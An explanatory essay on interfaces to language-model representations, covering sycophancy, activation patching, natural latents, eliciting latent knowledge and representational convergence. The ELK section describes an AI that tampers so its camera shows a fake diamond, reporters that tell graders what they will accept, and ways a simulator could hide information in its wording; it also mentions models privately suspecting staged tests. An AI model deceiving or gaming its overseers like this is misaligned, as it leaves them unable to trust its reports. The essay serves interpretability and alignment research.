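# Interfaces Between Human Concepts and Machine Representations

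## What an interface to a machine's representations has to do

Many complex systems carry information in an internal form, called a *representation*, that people cannot read. A chess engine carries information about the position on the board, a cell about its surroundings, and a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) about the person typing to it. An interface translates between representations and human concepts, so that a person can find out what the system represents and change what it does. Much of the work concerns neural networks, partly because researchers can record and alter everything inside one. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that such complete access is impossible with a living brain.

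A *concept* here is a reusable unit of knowledge that helps its holder classify, predict or act. For example, someone who has the concept of flattery can sometimes tell it from honest praise, guess what a flatterer will say next, and give flattering compliments less weight.

Suppose a woman pastes the first chapter of her novel into a chatbot, asks for comments, and gets back a page of praise. She wants to know whether the model is flattering her, and if it is, she wants it to stop.

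### From text to numbers and back

*Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the program picks one continuation at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The program produced the page of praise by repeating these steps.

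The pieces are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly match whole words, but the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers comes to 27 tokens, and *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four. The model then replaces each token with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning. Jurafsky and Martin print one with 50 entries, which begins 0.2638, −0.3183, −1.095. Training sets these values by having the model predict the next token across billions of tokens of text and adjusting its numbers slightly after each wrong guess. The entries work like coordinates on a map, so "sweet" ends up close to "honey" and "candy" and further from "soup".

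An embedding taken alone ignores context. Adding the context is the job of the *layers*, a stack of processing steps that the lists pass through in order. The stack has anywhere from 12 to 96 or more, by the count that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give in an earlier draft of the textbook. They use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." Put "wide" in place of "tired" and "it" means the road. A model that reads from left to right has not reached either word when it processes "it", so the list of numbers for "it" has to draw on both the chicken and the road. The mechanism that does this is attention. In simplified form, the output at position i is a weighted sum

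aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ

over every position j up to and including i. Here xⱼ is the list of numbers at position j, and the weight αᵢⱼ grows with the similarity between the lists at i and j; the weights at each position add up to one. (Real models first put each list through several learned transformations, and run many such sums side by side.) The layer adds the result to the list already there, a small network reworks each list separately, and the layer adds that in too.

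An *activation* is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the activation at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become the probabilities for the next token. Between the input and output text, whatever the model has computed about this woman and her chapter exists as activations.

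### Why the numbers are unreadable

An interface to a machine's representations has to handle a great many numbers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. That makes 131,072 numbers for a single token, and more than 650 million for a chapter of 5,000 tokens.

A bigger problem than the quantity of numbers is that a single number can mix unrelated concepts. If one of the 4,096 numbers measured only flattery, the woman could look it up and ignore the rest. Early neural network researchers hoped for something like this, following the old idea in neuroscience that the single neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system, but the idea did not hold up. Sharkey and colleagues review the evidence that single neurons, in artificial networks and in brains, respond to several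 unrelated things at once.

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network can represent more concepts than it has numbers, provided that each concept comes up rarely. Suppose a network has two numbers and represents flattery as (1, 0), politeness as (−0.5, 0.87) and cookery as (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is present at a time, the pair of numbers identifies it, but neither number corresponds to a single concept. For example, a first number of −0.5 fits politeness and cookery equally well. If all three concepts are present together, the pairs add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost, which is why the concepts have to be rare. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of all the numbers, and much of the practical work is finding these directions. Sharkey and colleagues note that nobody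 has settled whether superposition is a basic truth about networks or just a useful way of treating them.

### Two jobs, two gulfs

The general problem is older than language models. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) argued that whether a computer program feels easy or tedious to use depends on two gaps between a person's goals and the state of the machine. To cross the *gulf of execution*, the person must turn what she wants into actions the machine accepts. To cross the *gulf of evaluation*, she must turn what the machine displays into an answer to her question.

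Their example of the gulf of evaluation is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, but the only instrument shows the current level. He can work out the rate from the readings, but he has to watch for a while and do the subtraction in his head. A dial that shows the rate of change does this for him. Activations are an extreme case of the same problem. They may well contain the information about flattery, but no one can do the arithmetic needed to extract it in their head.

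An interface to representations therefore has two jobs. *Querying* brings information from the system to the person, across the gulf of evaluation. *Directing* carries the person's intention to the system, across the gulf of execution. The woman needs to query the model to find out whether its praise is flattery, and to direct it to make the flattery stop. If she directs it without being able to query it, she will not know whether the flattery has stopped or has only become harder to spot.

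Hutchins and colleagues also offer a test for any interface, whether it works by typing, pointing or turning a wheel: "Is it possible to say what one wants to say" in its language, and can the person say it concisely? These requirements conflict, because a specialised language makes a few things easy to say and others impossible, while a very general one permits everything but leaves all the planning to the user. Editing activations by hand would be about as general as an interface can get, but it would be useless to a novelist.

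### Asking the model is already an interface

The woman has a much better option, the chat box. She can type a query, "Are you flattering me?", or a direction, "Stop flattering me". The chat box translates her words into activations and the activations back into words, so she never has to see a number.

The chat box works because the model predicts the next token. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model assigns a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", because its training text contains many questions followed by their answers. Later training on instructions strengthens this tendency. The chat box also easily passes the 1985 test of what a user can say, since it accepts anything she can put into English.

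A user who can put a request into words may still put it badly. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, describe the trouble people have writing prompts that get good results. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) presents this "gulf of envisioning" alongside the two older gulfs, as the distance between what a user intends and the prompt she writes. For example, "Stop flattering me" might mean less praise, more criticism, or the same amount of praise for better reasons. A human editor would ask which, but language models tend not to, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, and so they often proceed on a wrong assumption about what the user wants.

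A deeper weakness of querying by chat is that the answer to "Are you flattering me?" comes from the same process that produced the praise. The model is likely to answer "No, I meant every word" whether or not the praise reflected the quality of the chapter. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), which otherwise favours learning about models by talking to them, concedes that "Models do not know why they behave as they do." It compares them to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to state the rules they follow.

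She also can't rely on her impression of the replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic, or flattering, answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. Naveed and Fain (2026) compared several AI personas in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. On one benchmark, the ordinary persona agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a strongly sycophantic persona and 54.8% for one meant to be objective. The objective persona stayed more accurate when users pushed back, but users rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Neither study asked people to identify the flattery, so perhaps some could have. But someone who judges replies by how good they seem will, on average, favour the flattering ones.

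### What access to activations could add

She could do better, without looking inside the model, by pasting in the same chapter and saying a stranger wrote it. If the model praises it less, she has good evidence that its response depends on who is asking. This test is easy and a sensible place to start, but it does not show what the model registered about the chapter the first time, and she would have to repeat it for every reply she doubts.

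Activations might fill that gap, because a model can carry information that never reaches its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a *verbalizer*, a language model trained to take an activation as input and describe it in words. In some of the company's safety tests of its Claude models, these descriptions suggested that the model suspected the situation was staged, while its written output contained no sign of this. It would interest the woman if the description of an activation from just before the first compliment mentioned wooden dialogue.

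A description alone would not show that the model uses the information it represents, so researchers intervene on its activations. In activation patching, which Lincroft and colleagues built into a browser tool for people with no technical training, the user runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then runs the Colosseum sentence again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation was enough to cause the difference. To apply this to the chapter, a researcher would copy an activation from the stranger's run into the author's run. If the model then praised the chapter less, the activation would contain information about authorship that the model uses.

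Besides giving a model new instructions, a user can change its behaviour by altering its representations, which is called *steering*.

It is less clear whether people outside research labs can use any of this. In *Interpretative Interfaces*, Benabdallah (2026) argues that chat confines users to a model's inputs and outputs, and proposes letting them follow a token through the layers and annotate what happens to it. The project is still at the design stage. Lincroft and colleagues ran a trial with 61 non-experts. Of the 32 who used the patching tool, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 who used an existing visual guide to how the models work. The study could not detect a difference between the groups on a knowledge test afterwards. Non-experts will evidently experiment with such a tool, but the trial doesn't show that they understand more after using it.

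### Three ways an interface can fail

An interface can fail because one side lacks the concept, because the translation is wrong, or because the person misreads a correct translation. Later sections examine these failures, which need different fixes. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, argues that research has mostly addressed one of them. He says a good explanation is faithful to the model, understandable to the person and effectively communicated, and that current methods concentrate on faithfulness.

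**A missing concept.** The woman's idea of flattery is roughly praise that the chapter has not earned. Researchers have no agreed definition of sycophancy, and they mostly measure it without asking any people about it, according to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025). A model may have no single counterpart to her idea either, only some mixture of agreeing, encouraging beginners and being polite. It is hard to show that a concept is absent, because the search tool may have missed it. In a case cited by Sharkey and colleagues, researchers searched a model for a unit that stood for refusing harmful requests. Dictionaries of units learned from general text had no good entry for it, but those learned from chat transcripts did.

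People can also lack a concept for something a machine represents. A small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) learned to do it with a Fourier transform, which expresses numbers in terms of waves. Someone who adds by carrying digits has no ready concept for that step, and the researchers worked it out only after the network had learned it.

**A wrong translation.** Both sides may have the concept, but the interface matches it to the wrong counterpart. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that when a text refers to a historical dynasty, their verbalizer may name a particular king whom the text never mentions. They call this *confabulation*. A reader can catch the invented king by looking at the text, but an invented motive would be much harder to catch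 because there is nothing to check it against. Directing a model can go wrong in the same way. An adjustment meant to remove flattery might remove courtesy instead, making the replies curt but no more honest.

Suppose the tool correctly reports that the concept of flattery is strongly present in the model's activations. The woman takes this as a confession. But she has just typed the word "flattering", and a model processing her question would represent flattery whether or not it had engaged in any. Lincroft and colleagues show how easily a similar mistake could happen with their own display, which lists the words closest to each layer's activation. At layer 20 of the Eiffel Tower sentence, the top word is "France" and "Paris" is third. The list is accurate, but it would be wrong to read it as the model's answer.

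They also review studies in which people looked at highlighted parts of an input and wrongly assumed that the model had relied on them. Most of that evidence comes from systems other than language models, so it only suggests that people may misread explanations of language models in the same way. A more accurate tool would not have corrected the woman's mistake, so some researchers also test the reader by measuring *simulatability*, which is how well a person can predict what a system will do after seeing an explanation of it.

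## When one system's concepts can be expressed in another's

The woman who suspects her chatbot of flattery can query it about flattery only if something in its activations corresponds to her idea. Accurate predictions on both sides don't guarantee this, because two minds can agree about everything they will ever observe and still explain it with different *latents*. A latent is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a coin. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the problem for scientific theories, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, looked for conditions that avoid it.

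Suppose two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, assign probabilities to what might happen and update them as evidence comes in. Both observe the same data, in two parts X₁ and X₂, and they agree on the probability of every possible outcome. Alice explains the data with a latent variable Λᴬ, and Bob explains it with Λᴮ. The question is when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

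### Two conditions for a guaranteed translation

*Mediation* means that the two parts of the data are independent for anyone who knows the latent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The latent accounts for everything that links the parts, so someone who knows it learns nothing about X₂ by looking at X₁.

*Redundancy* means that either part is enough to work out the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

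Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a *natural latent*, and temperature is one of their examples. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, a thermometer gives the same reading in any chunk, so temperature satisfies redundancy. For someone who knows the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one chunk gives no further information about the motion in a distant one, so temperature also satisfies mediation.

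A good model should explain how the parts of its data are related, so we can assume that Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, meaning that they are independent given its value. If Alice's latent is natural, it must then be a function of Bob's. For any fixed value of Bob's latent, anything Alice computes from X₁ is independent of anything she computes from X₂. But she can compute her latent from either part and get the same answer, so it is independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant. Alice's latent therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's, and Bob could list the pairs in a table.

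If Alice's latent mediates but lacks redundancy, it is not guaranteed to be a function of Bob's. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which mediates because X₁ can't vary with X₂ once its value is known. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if she can compute it from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so a guarantee that covers every mediating latent he might use requires redundancy, meaning that Alice can compute her latent from either variable alone.

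### A coin of unknown bias

Let X₁ be the first 500 flips of a coin and X₂ the next 500. Alice's latent is the coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, and she starts out thinking every bias equally likely.

Mediation holds exactly, since the flips are independent for anyone who knows the bias. Redundancy holds approximately. If 300 of the 500 flips in the first half are heads, Alice estimates the bias at 0.60, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 0.02. The second half will very probably give her a similar estimate, so the bias is approximately a natural latent.

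Suppose Bob predicts the same flips with a large neural network in which no number stands for the bias. If a researcher finds activations in the network that mediate between the two halves of the flips, those activations must encode the bias, perhaps along with other things. If she finds activations that can be estimated from either half alone, the bias must encode them. Activations that meet both conditions encode the same information as the bias, up to some error. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a similar example with a die.

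The errors add up in a simple way. Wentworth and Lorell measure them in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Let m be how far X₁ and X₂ are from independent given Bob's latent, and let r be the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only one part. Then

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ m + 2r

where H is the average uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's. In their worked case, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and records the median of a batch, which just says whether heads or tails came up more often. The other batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The bias mediates exactly, so m is 0, and the bias must fix the median to within about 0.12 bits.

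It also matters how precisely Alice specifies the bias. 500 flips can't determine its tenth decimal place, so rounding it improves redundancy. But rounding weakens mediation. If she rounds all the way to "favours heads", either half will usually be enough to tell her that, but the halves are no longer independent given that description. If she sees 450 heads in the first half, she should still expect about 450 in the second, not the 375 she would expect if she knew only that the coin favours heads.

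The result of the first flip fails both conditions. Someone who sees only the last 500 flips still has, on average, about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it, out of a possible 1. Knowing it also doesn't make the two halves independent. Alice may have a good reason to care about the first flip, such as a bet on it, but if Bob's model tracks only the bias, she can't express her concept in his terms.

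### How far the guarantee reaches

Flattery is a harder case than a coin. Suppose the woman divides the chatbot's page of praise into two paragraphs and asks whether flattery is a natural latent over them. If flattery means praise that the chapter hasn't earned, redundancy fails, because a paragraph of praise looks much the same whether or not the chapter deserved it. Another way of dividing the evidence might work better, but finding it would be most of the work.

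Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if the two parts of the data obey some strict constraint, such as equal temperature, and are otherwise independent. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests that everyday concepts like cars and trees will need structures that combine several latents, which the theory does not yet supply. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide up the data. It guarantees only that a translation exists, so they still have to work out which of Alice's words go with which of Bob's activations.

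The definition has changed. In March 2025 Wentworth and Lorell used a looser redundancy condition, which requires that dropping any one part of the data loses no information about the latent. Alice could then add a private coin toss to a natural latent and the result would still qualify, even though Bob could never recover the toss. The looser condition is easier to test for in data, so it would help to know that whenever a latent approximately meets it, some latent also approximately meets the strict one. Wentworth and Lorell gave a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, later found an invalid step they couldn't repair, and published a new proof in August 2026.

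### The case that no short translation exists

Bob can look up Alice's latent in a table, but the theorem doesn't limit the table's length. The serious disagreement is roughly about how long such a translation has to be. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) holds that most human concepts have a faithful and fairly short translation into the terms a powerful AI would use. This is known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. He guesses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, rejects it. Yudkowsky had written that an AI's thoughts would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

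The extreme version of this view is that the translation of a human concept would be too long to fit inside the system at all, which Wentworth calls an oversimplification. He takes seriously a version in which the translation is long, so engineers would need very high precision to install the concept they meant rather than a similar one. "Stop flattering me" would then only roughly capture what the woman wants, and tools for reading activations would find correlations that break down in new situations. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's position a probability of about 10 to 20%.

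Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is milder than the line Wentworth quotes. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons are part of the environment it has to predict. He expects more divergence over concepts that concern actions, and the most over concepts that depend on facts about the thinker, such as "easy to understand". A system with nothing like effort might have no single counterpart to that concept, and might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solve them. He adds that the concept is general enough that a mapping might exist after all.

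Flattery is a mixed case by this standard. The words praising a novel are in the environment, but whether the novel deserves the praise depends on human standards.

One commenter, ozziegooen, asked why any of this matters if the AI can talk with people about their concepts, as language models can, and so could perhaps do the translating itself. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, answered with a toy model of an AI that simulates the whole world as quantum fields. It can predict what people will say because its simulation contains them, but it doesn't use their concepts in its own reasoning. Given an exam question, it could work out which marks on the paper would lead the grader to award points without using the concepts in the question. Another commenter argued that such a system might behave well while a real person was there to approve or disapprove. With no one present,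 "what a person would accept" has to refer to something in the system's own model, which could differ from what any person would in fact accept.

Ebenezer Dukakis objected that a system trained to predict English text would have to become very good at translating its quantum fields into English, since its training would test little else. Lucius Bushnaq made a related point about values, arguing that people act enough like agents with goals that a system predicting them efficiently would probably represent those goals explicitly. Charlie Steiner was less hopeful, and compared people to a thermostat. A thermostat's behaviour fits both "wanting" the room to be at 20 degrees and "wanting" only its own sensor to read 20 degrees, so choosing between them is an act of interpretation, even for a smarter observer.

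Dukakis's argument seems strong for today's language models, which learn mostly from human writing. It also fits the measurements Wentworth and Lorell cite, in which separately trained networks largely converge on similar representations. The argument is less reassuring about a system trained on protein structures or camera images. It also doesn't rule out Wentworth's exam-taker, because a system can write excellent English about what graders want to hear.

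### Two reporters with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) also centres on the worry that an AI might answer by modelling its graders. Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI runs the machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Most of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some would let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake in its place or a picture of it in front of the camera.

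To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft, the predictor must somehow represent the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in complicated ones.

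They describe two reporters that this training could produce. For simplicity, they assume that both the predictor and the people reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. A person has one variable for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The *direct translator* finds the diamond among the predictor's points and gives the matching human answer. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and reports that.

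In every training case the person watching can tell what happened, so both reporters get perfect scores. When a robbery leaves no visible trace, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the graders make any mistakes in training, the human simulator scores higher because it copies them. A tool that the woman's chatbot company trained on people's judgements of flattery could have the same problem. It might learn to detect unearned praise, or only unearned praise that people can recognise.

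Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the most probable value under the system's own model. A system is *robustly capable* if it chooses the best available policy under any change in its environment. If the graders make mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system simulates the graders. If the graders are perfect during training but would err somewhere outside it, a training method that has no preference among robustly capable systems may produce either an honest system or one that simulates the graders.

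That second theorem shows that there is a risk but does not estimate how often things would go wrong. It also does not rule out methods that look at something besides behaviour. Friedl and colleagues set aside the earlier difficulty by assuming that the people and the system share the same variables, so the reporter problem would remain even if every concept had a perfect translation.

### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

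Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a remedy as a game. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which that training would produce a human simulator. The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely.

The builder's first proposals improve the answers used to train the reporter. For example, a trusted person could run the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then supply the correct answers. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates an ideally thorough viewer. Such a viewer would catch every trick a person could have thought of and miss only those that rely on facts nobody knows, for instance about transistors.

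The builder uses AI assistants to teach people more science. The breaker replies that training a network to predict something may take far less compute than training one to explain it. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold might take much less compute to train than one that can tell a biologist why they fold that way, so people would still lag behind the predictor.

One proposal is for people to replace their own model of the world with the best predictive model. The strongest objection is *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of things and categories that a model uses to describe the world. If an AI is guarding a diamond, for example, the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and a person using it could not tell whether the diamond was safe. The standard example of a mismatch is a person who thinks in solid objects and an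 AI that thinks in atoms, which Christiano and colleagues consider unlikely. They also imagine an AI that forecasts society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's categories are not recognisable abstractions.

The other family of remedies rewards or penalises something about the reporter's workings, or patterns across its answers, instead of seeking better answers. The Alignment Research Center, which published the SmartVault report, invited more ideas in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, though most of the proposals explored approaches it had already considered.

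| Training favours a reporter that… | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| is simple | A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human judgement | As the predictor grows, translation gets more complicated, while human judgement stays the same size | Christiano and colleagues |
| does little computation | The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | If the training cases are easy to judge, simulating a person may cost less than consulting a huge predictor | Christiano and colleagues |
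| relies on early stages of the prediction | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the video | A robber may rig the camera first and decide about the theft later, so what people will believe is clear before the truth is | Christiano and colleagues |
| works with only one predictor | A translator depends on how that predictor stores things | A simulator can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers for any other | Christiano and colleagues |
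| changes its answers as the predictor's state changes | Only a translator distinguishes a hidden theft from no theft | A simulator can treat the state as a source of random numbers | Alignment Research Center |
| gives useful information to another AI | True answers carry facts about the vault | A simulator can hide information in its wording, or in answers that nobody can check | Alignment Research Center |
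| changes its answers gradually | If a thief covers the camera a little faster each time, a simulator's answer flips abruptly | The predictor may store the world as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change to the state and a big one to the world | Alignment Research Center |

These counterexamples vary in strength. Christiano and colleagues thought the one against penalising computation left much more hope than those before it, since a clever choice of training cases might make simulation require a lot of computation. They were also unsure about their objection to another proposal, checking a reporter's answers for consistency across many situations. A simulator that reports tampering in one video but not in a nearly identical one would look suspicious. It could learn to give consistent answers, but they admitted that their argument that this would take little computation is far from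 conclusive. Christiano put the chance that a solution to the worst case exists at perhaps 50%.

### Adequate or fluent

A reporter answers one question at a time. Putting a whole activation into words raises another difficulty, familiar from machine translation. A translation is *adequate* if it preserves the meaning of the original, and *fluent* if it reads naturally to a native speaker. The two often conflict, and more so as the meaning gets more complicated.

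Adequacy and fluency can conflict sharply when translating activations. Anyone could write an activation out in binary, using "yes" for 1 and "no" for 0. This translation would be adequate, because a program could rebuild every number from it, but no one could read it. "The model is thinking about the weather" is fluent, but it is inadequate if the activation represents a forecast, a mood and part of a rhyme. A translation that is both adequate and fluent is easiest to find where the system's concepts resemble human ones.

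Training can reward both adequacy and fluency. To check adequacy, a second network turns the words back into an activation, and the training compares it with the original. To check fluency, the training measures how probable the words are as ordinary human writing. A translation can pass both checks and still be false. Suppose the two networks use "red" to mean blue and "blue" to mean red. The second network can still reconstruct the activation accurately, and "She picked a blue flower" is ordinary English. The fluency check might eventually catch this swap, because red flowers appear in love stories more often than blue ones, but it would have little evidence of a swap between words that appear in similar contexts. Translators between human languages limit this problem by using sentences whose meaning they know in both languages. For activations, the equivalent is to collect cases where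 people know independently what the model represents.

Even an honest translation might be too long to use. If one step of a model's processing took several textbooks to describe, nobody could read the description while the model was working. A length limit would force the translator to leave things out, and even a short text can be too dense, as a page of a graduate biochemistry textbook is for a layperson. Developers could instead train the model to use only representations that translate well, but this would limit it to thoughts that people can put into words, and a developer whose competitors had no such limit would be tempted to drop it.

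## How far human and machine representations overlap

Wentworth expects short translations between human concepts and a machine's, and thinks Yudkowsky expects much longer ones. Part of that disagreement depends on how much human and machine representations already resemble each other. Researchers can measure this by giving both systems the same items and comparing how each one arranges them. They can't compare activations directly, because the seventh number in one model's activation has no connection with the seventh in another's, and a person can offer only judgements.

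### Comparing systems that share no axes

Suppose system A places four items on a map, with the cat at (0, 0), the dog at (0, 1), the car at (4, 0) and the lorry at (6, 0). System B puts them at (10, 10), (9, 10), (10, 14) and (10, 16). No item has the same coordinates in both systems, but B's map is A's map rotated 90 degrees and shifted.

In *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), the researcher lists the distance between every pair of items in each system, six pairs in this case, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. The score is 1 if both systems put the pairs in the same order. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) also uses every pair, but its score depends on the sizes of the distances as well as their order, so it falls if one system stretches some distances more than others.

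*Mutual nearest neighbours* ignores distances and asks only which items sit closest together. For each of the n items, the researcher finds its k nearest neighbours in each system, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and counts how many appear in both:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The last method is to fit a linear map from one system to the other using items both have seen, then test it on items left out of the fitting. The quarter turn that maps A's cat, dog and car to B's also maps A's lorry to (10, 16), its position in B.

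These methods can disagree. System C keeps A's positions for the cat and dog but puts the car at (40, 0) and the lorry at (42, 0). System D records only size, on a single scale, with the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the car at 3 and the lorry at 6.5. Compared with A, C and D score as follows.

| System | Shared nearest neighbour (k = 1) | Rank correlation of distances | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the same map turned and moved | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
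| C, vehicles pushed far from animals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| D, size only | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

C and D are about equally similar to A on CKA but differ considerably on the other two measures. D scores fairly well on all three even though it does not represent the concept of an animal. Chance also raises scores when there are so few items, and a system that picked neighbours at random would score 0.33 in the first column.

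### The claim that models are converging

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the idea that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows.

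"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks also arranged photographs more similarly to one another. It then compared models trained only on pictures with models trained only on text, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

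They also gave an argument for why this should happen. When a model learns to tell which observations tend to occur together, in an idealised version of the training, the similarity it assigns to two observations equals, apart from a constant, how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If every event had exactly one picture and one caption, pictures and captions would have the same statistics, so a picture model and a text model would end up with the same similarities. Colours offer some support. Statistics about which colours appear together in images, and which colour words appear together in text, both give roughly the layout of colours that people perceive.

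Huh and colleagues acknowledged that real pictures and captions don't match one to one. A caption can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expected a system built for one narrow job, such as predicting protein structures, to have less reason to converge. The highest alignment score they found between vision and language models was only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

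### What later tests found

A score of 0.16 is well above chance, which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items. The chance level is much less obvious for other scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA rises with the size of the models even when their representations are unrelated. Larger models use more numbers to represent each item, which makes random patterns line up more when the set of items is fixed. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck.

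Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the data. They paired each picture with the wrong caption, repeated the search for the best match many times, and counted only the amount by which the real similarity exceeded nearly all the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

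Which items count as nearest neighbours depends on how many there are to choose from. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original 1,024 queries but let the models search for neighbours in larger collections. The score for 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of text models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

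Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both models may pick the same neighbour because it is the only other car. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible but different. When the number of neighbours grew with the collection, always covering the nearest 1%, the score held steady. The models seem to share broad categories but differ in how they rank items within them.

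On a standard set of labelled photographs, longer captions improved agreement between vision and language models only up to 100 to 250 words. Agreement then levelled off at 51–58% of the agreement between two good vision models when measured by RSA, and at 83–92% when measured by CKA. When Koepke and colleagues ranked newer language models by reasoning benchmarks, the original trend did not continue. The trend partly continued when they used benchmarks closer to plain text prediction.

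*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once, because their local measure ignored distances and their global ones used them. The paper introduced a global measure that also ignores distances. It finds the shortest network of links that joins all the items in each model, then counts the links that both networks contain. This score rose with model size, as the shared-neighbour score did. The paper then gave shared links less credit if their lengths differed between models. The neighbour score kept 86% of its value when the lengths had to match loosely, 39% under a stricter requirement and 6% under an even stricter one.

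In the latest of these papers, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) try to explain why the others disagree. They point out that the measures differ in strength, so one pair of models can pass a weak test and fail a strong one. Systems A and C above, for example, have the same order of distances but a CKA below 1. Shi and colleagues proved that in a simplified setting two learners with different training objectives end up with this same combination. They also found that about 88% of the links that You and colleagues counted as shared join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure mostly repeats the local one.

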